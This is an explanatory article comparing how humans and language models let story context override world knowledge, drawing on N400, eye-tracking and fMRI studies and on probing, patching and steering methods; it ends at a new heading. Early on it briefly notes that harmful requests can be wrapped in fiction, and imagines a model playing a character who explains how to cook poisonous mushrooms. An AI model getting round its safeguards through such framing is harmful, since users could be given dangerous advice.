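# How discourse context overrides world knowledge in humans and in language models

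## What does it mean for context to override knowledge?

Unlike "the peanut was salted", "the peanut was in love" contradicts what people know about peanuts. But Nieuwland and Van Berkum found in *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006) that listeners process "in love" more easily than "salted" after hearing a short story about a peanut who sings about a girl he has just met.

To understand a sentence, people use both the discourse context, which is the text or talk that comes before it, and world knowledge, which is what they already know about reality. The two usually agree. They conflict when a text contains a counterfactual premise, a statement that is false in reality but that the reader has to take as true for now. Fairy tales, thought experiments and much everyday "what if" talk depend on such premises.

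Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have examined these conflicts mostly by timing readers and recording their brain activity. More recently, researchers have studied similar conflicts in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model also draws on both its context, in the form of a prompt, and the facts it learned in training. The conflict matters in practice for models because developers train them to decline some harmful requests, and a user can place such a request inside a story.

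### Four senses of "override"

Suppose a novelist writes that the death cap, in reality one of the most poisonous mushrooms, is harmless and delicious in a certain valley. That sentence could override a reader's knowledge in four different ways.

Context could change which word the reader expects. When the next sentence begins "Anna fried the death caps and served them for", the word "supper" is less surprising than it would be in a newspaper. This change might need no reasoning. A few earlier words about cooking could produce some of it.

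The false claim could also serve as a premise for inferences within the story. The reader concludes that Anna's guests will be alive in the morning, although the novelist has not said so. The reader reaches this conclusion by combining the false premise with many true beliefs that it does not affect, such as the belief that people who eat a harmless supper normally survive the night. Psychologists call the result a situation model, a mental representation of the state of affairs the text describes.

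Context would have a much stronger effect if it changed what the reader believes about the real world. For example, a reader might finish the novel thinking that real death caps are safe to eat, which the novelist probably never intended.

Finally, the sentence could change what a reader or model does. A reader might go out and pick wild mushrooms. A language model playing Anna might tell its user how to cook them, when it would otherwise have warned against eating them.

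Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A logic student can reason from false premises without believing them. A model could write Anna's recipe while its internal state still marked death caps as poisonous, in which case its conduct would have changed without a change in its knowledge. A reader could expect "supper" because of the frying but never work out what the premise implies for the guests. It makes sense to ask about expectation, inference, belief and conduct in that order, and to require separate evidence for each. Researchers' measurements differ a good deal in which of the four they can assess.

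### What the N400 measures

Most of the evidence on expectation in people comes from the electroencephalogram, or EEG, a record of small voltage changes that electrodes pick up at the scalp when large groups of neurons become active together. The response to a single word is too small to see in the raw recording, so researchers present many words of the same kind and average the stretches of recording around them, aligned to the moment each word begins. Activity unrelated to the word averages out, while activity that recurs at the same delay remains (Beres, 2017, *Time is of the Essence*). Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so 30 trials would leave about 18% of the noise in a single trial. The surgical guideline *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring* gives this square-root rule for a related kind of recording.

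Nieuwland and Van Berkum recorded and processed the EEG in a fairly standard way. They recorded from 30 places on the scalp, 500 times a second. They corrected for eye and muscle movements, subtracted the average voltage of the 150 milliseconds before each critical word, and discarded any stretch that still went beyond 75 microvolts in either direction. They measured the N400 as the mean voltage between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the word began.

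The N400 is a negative swing in this averaged signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it in 1980 with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". Every content word produces an N400, so researchers compare its size between conditions. The worse a word fits its context, the larger (more negative) the N400. Even words that make sense can produce N400s of different sizes. In *The Electrophysiology of Discourse and Conversation* (2008), Van Berkum describes a story in which a knight sees a dragon threatening a sorcerer and quickly reaches for a weapon; "lance" produces a larger N400 than "sword". Some errors that readers plainly notice do not affect the N400. Beres lists a word suddenly printed in capitals and simple grammatical slips such as "four leg".

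World knowledge also affects the N400, so there is an effect for a story to override. *Beyond the sentence given* (Hagoort and van Berkum, 2007) reviews an experiment that used sentences about Dutch trains, which are yellow. Dutch readers showed an N400 effect to "The Dutch trains are white", a sentence whose only fault is that it is false. The effect's distribution over the scalp did not differ from that for "The Dutch trains are sour".

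The effects of a wider story are similar in size to effects within a sentence. In *Semantic Integration in Sentences and Discourse* (1999), van Berkum, Hagoort and Brown had people read "Jane told the brother that he was exceptionally slow" after a story in which the brother had been quick. "Slow" produced an N400 1.95 microvolts larger than "quick" did. When a new group read the same sentences without the stories, the difference fell to 0.88 microvolts, though the researchers had hoped for zero. The story's effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), so its size is uncertain. For comparison, replacing "grave" with "pencil" in an isolated sentence about mourners produced a difference of 1.34 microvolts.

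Researchers have long disputed what the brain is doing when it produces an N400. On the integration account, the size of the N400 reflects the effort of fitting a word's meaning into the interpretation built so far. Hagoort and van Berkum read it this way. On the retrieval account, it reflects how hard it is to fetch the word's meaning from long-term memory. A story can make fetching easier because what a listener has just heard is a good memory cue. Van Berkum used the integration account in 1999 but by 2008 preferred the retrieval account, because it also covers cases with no sentence to integrate anything into. For example, word frequency and repetition change the N400, and so does a film clip in which a man puts shaving cream on his chin and then picks up a rolling pin.

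Integration has the hardest time explaining cases where a word makes no sense but the N400 stays small. *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) discusses one. In "John entered the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu", the menu is unremarkable. Changing "entered" to "left" makes the menu odd, but the N400 to "menu" does not grow. It does grow when John enters an apartment instead and nothing nearby has to do with menus. The association between words such as "restaurant" and "menu" was enough to keep the N400 small.

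In *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension*, Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of association and expectancy. Forty German speakers read about a lumberjack who either sharpened or ate an axe, after he had either stacked wood or watched a film. Wood is associated with axes but doesn't affect whether anyone would eat one. Both association and expectancy changed the N400, but only expectancy changed the P600, a positive swing that starts around 600 milliseconds after the word. They take this as support for a theory in which the N400 tracks retrieval and the P600 tracks integration. Others hold hybrid views, in which the N400 reflects some of each, and the question remains open.

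Which of the four senses of override the N400 evidence supports depends on what the N400 reflects. If it reflects integration, a small response to "in love" suggests that listeners have fitted a peanut in love into their situation model. If it reflects retrieval, the same response shows only that the story made the meaning of "in love" easy to retrieve, and other evidence is needed to show that listeners reason from the premise. On either account, the response doesn't show what listeners believe about real peanuts.

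### Surprisal

Language models have no scalp to record from, but they do assign a probability to every possible next word. From this researchers compute surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of a word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

The unit is the bit. With invented figures for the word "supper" in Anna's story:

without the premise, P = 1/1024, so surprisal = −log₂(1/1024) = 10 bits  
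with the premise, P = 1/4, so surprisal = −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits

Each bit is a factor of two, so here the premise makes the word 256 times more probable. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, the effort a person needs to process a word is proportional to its surprisal. If so, a model's surprisal should predict the N400.

Surprisal from a language model often predicts the size of the N400. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) recorded brain responses as people read sentences such as "On his vacation, he got some much needed", ending in "rest", "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". Surprisal from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, accounted for the size of the N400 better than human plausibility ratings or measures of how similar the last word was to the words before it. Krieger and colleagues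 found much weaker support for surprisal when they tested three German models on three experiments, including the restaurant and lumberjack ones. Surprisal matched neither the N400 nor the P600 consistently, and associations between words distorted it, most of all in the smaller models.

The two studies used different designs as well as different models. Michaelov and colleagues varied the last word of a sentence, while the experiments that Krieger and colleagues used varied the context before a fixed word. To measure how a story affects readers' responses to a word, an experimenter has to compare the same word with and without the story, and surprisal did worse on that comparison. A drop in surprisal is still good evidence about the model's own expectations, whatever it implies about human readers.

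### Inside a transformer

Surprisal describes a model's output and leaves open how the model arrived at it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few of their parts are needed to follow the work on what happens inside. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so that in outline

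new vector = old vector + output of attention heads + output of feed-forward layer

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, while a feed-forward layer works on each token's vector separately. Both are governed by the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. The model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts it can supply without finding them in the prompt. In Anna's story, the premise that death caps are harmless appears only earlier in the prompt, so only attention heads can carry it to the tokens about the supper. The fact that death caps are poisonous is in the weights, and the model can add it at any layer.

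Models with nearly the same output can differ internally. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, took the vectors at each layer of small models and converted them into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92, but support for the words people had suggested jumped sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and rose gradually across layers in Pythia. They warn against treating surprisal from different models as interchangeable, and the same caution applies to any claim that "language models" handle a counterfactual premise in one way.

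### Probing, patching and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text. Researchers label sentences, for example as true or false, and look for a direction in the activation space that separates the two groups. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues trained a truth probe for every attention head in LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs about common misconceptions. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on pairs not used in training. The probes did about 40% better overall than the model's own answers, so the activations contained information that did not reach the output.

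A successful probe shows that an outsider can decode some information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a forester can read a tree's age from its rings, although nothing in the tree counts them. A probe may also have learned to detect something that correlates with truth, such as how familiar a sentence is. In ordinary training sentences, "true" and "true according to this text" coincide, so a probe could have learned either. The two can differ in stories, and we can only tell which one the probe learned by testing it on sentences where they do.

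Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a piece of information. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one word, such as "In this valley death caps are harmless. Anna ate one and felt" and the same text with "poisonous" in place of "harmless". Suppose the model continues with "fine" after the first and "ill" after the second. The researcher then repeats the "harmless" run but replaces one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last token, with the corresponding activation from the "poisonous" run. If the probability shifts from "fine" towards "ill", that head was carrying information about the premise. Repeating this for every head and layer maps how the premise reaches the answer. A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another component may be carrying the same information.

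Steering is also an intervention, but it uses a vector the researcher chooses instead of one taken from another run. Li and colleagues picked the attention heads whose probes had performed best and, at every token the model produced, shifted their output in the truthful direction by a fixed multiple of its usual spread. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The direction therefore has some causal influence on what the model writes. Steering is weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention, because a large enough shift can move activations to values they would never otherwise take. It can also have unintended effects. Li and colleagues found that truthfulness traded off against helpfulness, and had to tune the strength of the shift to balance them.

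## Can a story make an impossible sentence easier to understand than a true one?

People easily follow stories about talking animals, so at some point the story must override what they know about animals. Psycholinguists have disagreed about when. Some held that listeners first work out what a sentence means on its own and only then consider the story around it. Others held that the story affects comprehension from the start. The two views place the story's effect a few hundred milliseconds apart, so researchers turned to EEG.

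### The two-step and one-step views

On the two-step view, listeners first use a sentence's grammar and the stored meanings of its words to build a meaning that is the same in every context. They then relate that meaning to the story, the speaker and the situation. In "The girl comforted the clock", the verb "comfort" requires an animate (living) object, but the stored meaning of "clock" includes being inanimate. The first step should therefore fail even in a story about a depressed clock, and the story can repair the failure only in the second step.

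On the one-step view, listeners use word meanings and the wider story at the same time, giving each more or less weight depending on how strong and relevant it is. A good enough story about a depressed clock could therefore make the sentence immediately easy to understand.

Earlier evidence favoured the one-step view but didn't settle the matter. Van Berkum, Zwitserlood and colleagues (2003), in *When and how do listeners relate a sentence to the wider discourse?*, played people spoken stories like the one about Jane and her quick brother. The N400 effect began 150 to 200 milliseconds after the start of "slow", when listeners had heard only its first two or three speech sounds. Without the stories, the effect disappeared. "Slow" and "quick" fit the sentence equally well on its own, so on the two-step view neither word should cause trouble in the first step. A defender of that view could reply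 that the second step comes very early. A better test needs a sentence that makes sense only in its story.

Nieuwland and Van Berkum designed their 2006 experiments to test this. They chose animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, because it ought to be hard to override. Many languages mark the distinction in their grammar, and some researchers think people are born with it.

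### The yacht and the psychotherapist

Experiment 1 used recordings of 60 Dutch stories, each six sentences long. In one, a psychotherapist receives a visit from a yacht with emotional problems. The yacht says that everything in life has gone wrong and starts crying, the psychotherapist consoles it and advises it to be honest with itself, and the yacht finally cries out that it is terrified of water. The other version of the story is identical except that the visitor is a sailor.

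Each listener heard 30 stories about an object and 30 about a person, never both versions of the same story, mixed with 90 ordinary stories about people. Their only task was to listen. Nieuwland and Van Berkum tested 31 students and excluded seven because too much of their EEG was unusable, which left 24. The researchers compared the responses to "yacht" and "sailor" in the first, third and fifth sentences, where the noun goes with a verb that requires a living being. They also compared the responses to the verbs just before the noun in the third and fifth sentences.

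| Word | Sentence | F(1,23) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun ("yacht" or "sailor") | 1 | 5.82 | .024 |
| Noun | 3 | 0.19 | .667 |
| Noun | 5 | 0.95 | .761 |
| Verb ("consoled") | 3 | 3.58 | .071 |
| Verb ("advised") | 5 | 0.02 | .879 |

F compares the size of a difference with how much that difference varied between listeners. By chance alone it averages about 1. In the first sentence "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor". In the third and fifth sentences Nieuwland and Van Berkum detected no difference between the nouns. (The F for the fifth sentence looks like a misprint, since a p of .761 goes with an F of 0.095.)

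Each listener heard 30 of these odd stories in a session, and the first sentence still produced an effect on average. Listeners apparently needed some introduction to each new object, even though they knew the experiment contained talking objects.

The verbs gave a more curious result. "Consoled" produced a somewhat larger N400 in the yacht stories than in the sailor stories, even though "The psychotherapist consoled" is an ordinary way to begin a sentence. Nieuwland and Van Berkum suggest that listeners already expected "yacht" to come next and did not yet fully accept it. The evidence for this is thin. The effect was significant only between 400 and 700 milliseconds (p = .044), not in the 300 to 600 millisecond window they used everywhere else, and by the fifth sentence it was gone in both windows.

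They conclude that a strong story can "completely overrule" a violation of animacy. The word "completely" goes further than this experiment does. A non-significant difference among 24 people doesn't show that there is no difference, and the published figures make it possible to estimate how large a difference could have escaped detection. For two conditions averaged over all electrodes,

difference = √(2 × F × MSE ÷ (listeners × electrodes))

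where MSE, the mean square error, measures how much the difference varied from listener to listener. With 24 listeners and 30 electrodes this gives

sentence 1: √(2 × 5.82 × 37.23 ÷ 720) ≈ 0.78 microvolts  
sentence 3: √(2 × 0.19 × 30.44 ÷ 720) ≈ 0.13 microvolts

The 95% margin of error on the figure for sentence 3 is about 0.6 microvolts either way, so an effect of nearly half a microvolt, more than half the size of the original, could have remained. The margin for sentence 5 is 0.5 microvolts.

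Nieuwland and Van Berkum also don't report a test of whether the effect was larger in sentence 1 than in the later sentences. Of two effects of similar size, one can easily be significant and the other not. Experiment 1 shows that a yacht in therapy is hard to process at first and suggests that the difficulty shrinks, but it can't show that the difficulty goes away.

### The peanut

Experiment 2 relies on a difference between conditions rather than a null result. Forty-two students listened to 60 stories, each about an object that behaves like a person. In the peanut story, a woman watches a smiling peanut dance, and his song suggests that he is crazy about a girl. The fifth sentence describes the peanut as either "salted" or "in love". Each student heard 30 stories with the ordinary description and 30 with the impossible one. The two sets of words were closely matched in length and frequency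 in spoken Dutch.

If readers process word meanings before taking the story into account, "in love" should produce the larger N400, because peanuts have no feelings. If the story overrides those meanings from the start, "salted" should produce the larger N400. Nieuwland and Van Berkum found a larger N400 to "salted" (F(1,41) = 27.14). By the same formula, the difference is about 1.1 microvolts, give or take 0.4.

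Of the two experiments, only the second supports the claim that a story can make an impossible sentence *easier* to understand than a true one. In Experiment 1, the yacht became at best as easy to process as the sailor.

Experiment 2 also helps answer the objection that listeners in Experiment 1 had stopped paying attention because they found the stories silly. Listeners who had tuned out wouldn't react to a yacht, or to anything else. In interviews afterwards, all the listeners in Experiment 1 said the stories were entertaining and easy to grasp, but they may have been polite. Experiment 2 provides better evidence against the objection, because its listeners reacted strongly to "salted" near the end of equally odd stories.

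Repetition is the more serious worry. By the fifth sentence listeners had heard "yacht" several times, and repeating a word changes its N400. Nieuwland and Van Berkum answer that people still notice a misplaced "a" or "he", although they hear those words constantly. This is not very convincing, because people can notice an error without producing a larger N400, as they do with simple grammatical slips. They also point out that the verb effect disappeared between the third and fifth sentences even though the verbs were different words. That would be a good argument if the verb effect were more secure. Their strongest reply is that "salted" and "in love" had each not occurred in the story before the N400 to them was measured, so repetition can't explain the difference between them. But phrases such as "crazy about her" may still have made "in love" easier through word association alone.

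### Does the reversal refute the two-step view?

It refutes the strict version if, as Nieuwland and Van Berkum assume in a note, a listener whose first interpretation runs into serious difficulty will produce a large N400. If the retrieval account of the N400 is right, that assumption may be false, because any difficulty in combining "in love" with "peanut" might appear only later, in the P600. Nieuwland and Van Berkum report only the N400 window for Experiment 2, so they could have missed this later effect.

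The experiment could have counted heavily against the two-step view but only mildly against the one-step view. Supporters of the one-step view hold that story and word meaning compete according to their strength, so if "in love" had produced the larger N400, they could have said that this particular story was too weak. The result should therefore raise confidence in the one-step view less than if it had confirmed a bold prediction.

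### Did "in love" get easier, or "salted" harder?

Comparing two words in the same story doesn't show which of them the story affected. "Salted" is true to life but a strange thing to mention about a singing peanut. Jiang and Filik (2025), in *Expecting the unexpected*, argue that the story had turned the peanut from a food into something like a person, so "salted" conflicted with the story. They still attribute the results of such experiments mainly to the story making the impossible description easier to understand. Experiment 2 has no condition that could show which word the story affected, such as one with a human character who is in love.

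In a 2019 experiment in English, researchers at the University of California, Davis, played four-sentence stories to 24 students. The main character was either an uncle or a pepper, and the last sentence described the character as either panicked or spicy. Each student heard 160 of these stories, 40 for each combination, along with 40 ordinary ones. After every story they answered a true-or-false question, such as whether the pepper had ridden a horse, and 93.6% of their answers were correct.

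For the pepper, "spicy" produced a larger N400 than "panicked" (p = .031). This repeats the peanut result in another language, with new stories and a smaller group, though much less decisively. A new comparison found no detectable difference between the responses to "panicked" for the pepper and for the uncle, in either the N400 window or the later P600 window. So by the fourth sentence, a panicking pepper was about as easy to process as a panicking uncle, though again, a sample of 24 people may be too small to reveal a difference. This partly addresses the concern that the peanut experiment missed a difficulty that arose after the N400 window.

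"Spicy" was easier after "pepper" than after "uncle" (p = .001), which suggests that listeners' knowledge of real peppers still made the word somewhat easier to process. The statistical evidence for treating the two characters differently was only marginal in the N400 window (p = .091) but strong in the P600 window (p = .0002). No one in this experiment heard "the pepper was spicy" without a story, so it is unknown how much the story added to the difficulty of "spicy".

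The Davis researchers also followed the stories from the beginning. In the first sentence, a verb such as "loved" produced a larger positive response when the subject was a pepper, starting in the N400 window and continuing into the P600 window. The yacht had instead produced a larger N400. By the second sentence the difference had disappeared. Unlike Nieuwland and Van Berkum, they tested the change between sentences directly. The change was barely significant in both windows at electrodes along the middle of the head (p = .045 and .047) and not significant at the sides (p = .062 and .154). In the third sentence, calling the pepper "he" or "she" caused no detectable difficulty.

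One effect did not fade. "Pepper" produced a larger N400 than "uncle" at the start of both the second and fourth sentences (p = .004 overall). The researchers point out that English speakers generally expect the subject of a sentence to be alive. A few sentences about a friendly pepper changed what listeners expected of that pepper, but apparently did not override this general expectation about subjects.

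### Familiar worlds, dreams and fairies

Writers can also use fictional worlds that people already know, as Filik and Leuthold did in a 2008 N400 study. A cat picking up a chainsaw is normally absurd, but *Children's and adults' use of fictional discourse and semantic knowledge for prediction* (Lee, Chambers and colleagues, 2022) reports that adults show only a mild N400 effect when the cat is Tom from *Tom and Jerry*. Listeners had to learn from the story what the peanut could do, whereas Tom's name is enough to bring the relevant knowledge to mind. The familiar character reduces the N400 effect but doesn't reverse it.

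Reading times also provide evidence of a reversal with familiar characters. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Foy and Gerrig gave adults stories about ordinary people and about Superman. In the Superman stories, people took longer to read that Superman died from a gunshot than that the bullets bounced off his chest.

Since 2020, researchers have varied how much the context helps. In *The cheese was green with envy*, an EEG experiment on sentences about food, participants received only a minimal description of a fictional world. Sentences that conflicted with general knowledge produced a larger N400 than sentences that agreed with it when both were about the real world, but the two kinds did not differ when they were about the fictional world. The brief description therefore removed the detectable effect but did not reverse it. In a memory test afterwards, participants were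 better at recalling the sentences that agreed with general knowledge in both conditions.

Jiang and Filik used a context that gave even less support. They had people read about dreams, in which anything can happen but nothing in particular has to. In one example, someone dreams of putting meat and vegetables in either the refrigerator or the wardrobe. At first, reading followed real-world knowledge, but by the end of the sentence people read the refrigerator version more slowly than the wardrobe version. The dream mainly made the refrigerator version harder to read and did little to make the wardrobe version easier, perhaps because people expect a dream worth describing to contain something odd. The same reversal can therefore arise either because a detailed story directly supports the impossible word or because a vague one makes the ordinary word less expected.

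Lee and colleagues tested whether listeners use a story to predict what comes next. A narrator introduces Chloe the fairy, who snacks on snow instead of cake and wears boxes instead of shoes. The listener then sees pictures of all four objects and hears "Chloe is eating up the snow". An eye tracker records where the listener looks during "eating", before the word "snow". The story has mentioned both cake and snow, so recent mention alone doesn't favour either. Adults were better than seven-year-olds at setting aside what people normally eat. The children had shown in a practice task that they could remember such stories, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference. It seems to take years of practice for listeners to use a story to set aside ordinary knowledge this well at the speed of speech.

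None of these experiments exactly repeats the peanut study, but together they make it very likely that context can remove much of the extra difficulty of an impossible sentence. The evidence that context can make an impossible sentence easier to understand than a true one is good but narrower, and the N400 evidence for this comes mainly from two experiments with detailed, cartoon-like stories.

### Accepting an anomaly and missing it

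A small N400 to an impossible phrase may also occur because the listener didn't notice anything wrong. Nieuwland and Van Berkum had found this earlier, in a 2005 study using realistic stories in which an object suddenly replaced a human character the listeners already knew. The swap made no sense, yet it produced no N400 effect. They concluded that listeners had briefly experienced a semantic illusion, in which a faulty sentence seems to make sense. They compared it to change blindness, the failure to see a large change in a picture.

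Readers can have similar illusions within a single sentence. In "the cop that the thief arrested", the roles are reversed, but "arrested" sometimes produces only a small N400 because cops, thieves and arrests are closely associated. *The role of syntactic and semantic cues in preventing temporary illusions* (Stone and Rabovsky, 2025), a study of 74 native German speakers, found that readers can avoid the illusion if neutral information delays the verb.

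In an illusion, the listener has misinterpreted the sentence and would notice the mistake on a second look. Someone who accepts that the peanut is in love has understood the story correctly, so there is no mistake to notice. The N400 alone can't distinguish the two cases, but other evidence from the 2006 experiments can. Listeners reacted to the yacht when it first appeared, so they had not overlooked what it was. They also reacted to "salted", which someone only half following the story might well have let pass.

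Almost all of the listeners reported picturing the objects as cartoon characters that walked and talked like people, possibly with arms, legs and a face. One instead took "peanut" to be a person's nickname. Nieuwland and Van Berkum suggest that listeners "bracket" their knowledge of living and non-living things for the length of the story and project human traits onto the object. If so, the story changed what listeners took "peanut" to refer to, and they didn't need to revise what they knew about real peanuts.

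## Does real-world knowledge stay active while people read about unreal worlds?

Listeners who accept that a peanut is in love still know what peanuts are. That knowledge could have no effect until the story ends, or it could keep affecting how they process each new word. The peanut listeners heard several sentences of a cartoon-like story before the words being tested. Other researchers have used shorter contexts, some of which could pass for news. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, readers briefly have trouble with a word that is false or absurd in the real world, even though the text has just prepared them for it, but in others the researchers detected no such trouble.

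### Roundabouts in Venice

*The interaction of discourse context and world knowledge in online sentence comprehension* (Hald, Steenbeek-Planting and Hagoort, 2007) used contexts that sound like ordinary reports. Participants listened to two or three sentences about a topic such as Venice, then read a final sentence on a screen, word by word. One context described a city surrounded by water, where tourists take gondola tours. The other described a growing number of cyclists in the inner city, to which the council had responded by replacing traffic lights with road layouts that ease traffic flow. The final sentence mentioned either the city's many canals or its many roundabouts.

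Each reader saw 40 items in each of the four combinations of context and word. No context contained the critical word or a close associate of it. Hald and colleagues tested 27 people but excluded 11 because of eye movements, muscle tension or recording problems, leaving only 16. A separate group of 16 completed the final sentences themselves, which showed what each context led people to expect.

| Context | Word | Voltage (microvolts) | Difference from baseline | p | Completions with this or a similar word |
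|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists | canals | 3.01 | baseline | – | 85% |
| Tourists | roundabouts | 0.12 | −2.89 | < .001 | 1% |
| Cyclists | roundabouts | 1.76 | −1.25 | .027 | 58% |
| Cyclists | canals | 2.18 | −0.83 | .046 | 28% |

A lower voltage means a larger N400. After the tourist context, "roundabouts" produced a much larger N400 than "canals". The cyclist context, with its few words about traffic, reduced this gap by about 85%, from 2.89 to 0.42 microvolts, and the remaining difference was not significant (p = .416). But it did not make "roundabouts" easier to process than "canals". Hald and colleagues conclude that neither context nor world knowledge overrides the other.

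Part of their argument compares "roundabouts" after the cyclist context with "canals" after the tourist context. This comparison isn't quite fair, because people expected "canals" more strongly (85% against 58%), and less expected words generally produce larger N400s. Comparing the two words after the same cyclist context is more informative. There, people completed the sentence with something like "roundabouts" twice as often as with something like "canals", so if only expectation mattered, "roundabouts" should have produced the smaller N400. It didn't, which suggests that readers' knowledge of Venice still affected their response. The completions are only a rough guide, though, because in 69 of the 160 items nobody supplied the exact critical word.

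The cyclist context also has no counterfactual premise. A city can have both canals and roundabouts, so someone who hears a report about its traffic has no reason to forget the canals. The experiment shows how readily people accept surprising news about the real world, but not what they do when a text requires them to set a fact aside.

### The same design in a brain scanner

In *When Elephants Fly* (2009), Menenti, Petersson and colleagues repeated the design with 32 people in a functional MRI scanner. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by seconds, so it can show where the brain responds but not whether knowledge or context acts first.

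Menenti and colleagues concentrated on the inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low in each frontal lobe. In 2004, Hagoort and colleagues had scanned 14 people reading about Dutch trains and found that parts of this fold on the left responded more strongly to both the false "white" and the senseless "sour". Menenti and colleagues examined two areas on the left and the two matching areas on the right. In one of their contexts, early sketches showed Donald Duck's nephews as well-behaved boys in hats and scarves. In another version, the sketches showed them as bad boys in striped sweaters and masks. The final sentence called the nephews either boy scouts, as readers know them, or thieves.

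After the ordinary context, all four areas responded more strongly to words like "thieves". After the context that supported "thieves", this effect was no longer detectable in the two areas on the right, but one of the two areas on the left still contained a small cluster that responded more strongly to "thieves". This remaining response can't easily be explained by the word being unexpected, because people who completed these sentences after the supporting context gave the unusual word slightly more often than the ordinary one (43% against 34%).

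Menenti and colleagues suggest that the left inferior frontal gyrus keeps detecting the mismatch with long-term memory, while the right helps to build the situation model. The evidence for this division is weaker than the evidence that context matters. Context significantly reduced the effect on the right but not on the left, and they don't report directly testing whether the two sides differed. The remaining response also fell short of significance when they averaged over the whole area (p = .068). *Establishing propositional truth-value in counterfactual and real-world contexts during sentence comprehension* (Nieuwland, 2012) also reports that the left and right inferior frontal gyri differ in sensitivity, in this case to counterfactual sentences.

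Another region, the left angular gyrus towards the back of the brain, responded mainly to words that didn't fit the context. It responded more to "thieves" when the boys were well behaved and more to "boy scouts" when they were masked. So even within one experiment, whether knowledge stays active may depend on which brain region researchers examine.

### Carrots for vegetarian cats

Eye tracking can separate early from late effects while people read at their own pace. A reader's eyes don't glide along a line. They rest on one spot, jump to the next, and sometimes jump back. Researchers divide a sentence into short regions and compute several measures for each:

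- First-pass reading time is the time from when the eyes first enter a region until they first leave it in either direction.
- First-pass regressions out are jumps back to earlier text during the first reading of a region.
- Regression path time runs from first entering a region until the eyes move past it to the right, so it includes any rereading of earlier text.
- Total reading time is all the time spent on a region, including later visits.

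A long first-pass reading time on a word suggests that readers had trouble with it almost immediately. If they make regressions (looks back to earlier text) from the words that follow, this suggests that they had trouble fitting the word into the text.

In *Anomalies in Real and Counterfactual Worlds* (2008), Ferguson and Sanford used these measures in three experiments with 36 students each. The texts began with either an ordinary statement about hungry cats pestering their owners or a counterfactual premise, "If cats were vegetarians they would be cheaper for owners to look after." The next sentence described families giving their cat a bowl of either carrots or fish, which it happily gobbled down. The critical region was "carrots and" or "fish and".

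| Context | Word | First-pass time in critical region (ms), Exp. 1 / 2 / 3 | Regressions out of the next region, Exp. 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cats | carrots | 327 / 342 / 302 | 31.6% / 28.2% / 22.2% |
| Real cats | fish | 296 / 346 / 288 | 11.8% / 23.6% / 17.1% |
| Vegetarian cats | carrots | 328 / 343 / 324 | 8.8% / 22.3% / 17.9% |
| Vegetarian cats | fish | – / 344 / 285 | – / 30.3% / 24.1% |

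In Experiment 1, which had no condition where vegetarian cats ate fish, readers spent about 30 milliseconds longer on "carrots" than on "fish", whether or not the text had just introduced vegetarian cats. The context had an effect by the next few words, from which readers jumped back to earlier text on 32% of trials when real cats had eaten carrots but on 9% when vegetarian cats had. Total reading time on "carrots" also fell from 504 milliseconds with real cats to 385 with vegetarian cats, close to the 357 for "fish".

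The word "vegetarians" might have affected how people read "carrots" just because the two are associated, so in Experiment 2 Ferguson and Sanford also put it in the ordinary context: "Evolution dictates that cats are carnivores and cows are vegetarians." First-pass times were then almost identical in all four conditions. The early effect appeared instead in regressions out of the critical region, which they interpret as further evidence that readers check the text against reality. But most of that effect came from the ordinary context, where "carrots" produced 14.6% regressions and "fish" 8.1%. With vegetarian cats, the figures were 10.1% and 8.1%. They don't report a separate test of that two-point gap, which is smaller than the standard error of the "carrots" figure alone (2.6 points), so Experiment 2 provides little evidence about early difficulty in the unreal world.

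Experiment 3, which returned to the ordinary context about hungry cats and changed "could feed" to "would feed", provides better evidence. With vegetarian cats, readers spent 39 milliseconds longer on "carrots" than on "fish" at first pass. With real cats, the gap was only 14 milliseconds. If readers simply checked each word against reality, "carrots" should slow them by about the same amount in both contexts, so the larger gap with vegetarian cats is puzzling. It could be due to chance. Ferguson and Sanford also suggest that readers may spend some of the extra time fitting the word into the counterfactual world.

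The later measures show that readers did take the premise into account. In Experiments 2 and 3, readers' eyes jumped back more often when vegetarian cats were given fish than when they were given carrots. The peanut study found a similar reversal, but this one appeared a few words later. Ferguson and Sanford conclude that readers first check a statement against what they know about the real world and very soon afterwards fit it into the imagined one. This restores some support for the two-step view, in which context has an effect only after an initial stage.

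They also argue such a check is useful. In one novel set during the Dutch tulip craze, a man mistakes a valuable tulip bulb for an onion and slices it for lunch. Readers enjoy the scene only if they remember what the bulb really is.

### Who would have reached the moon first?

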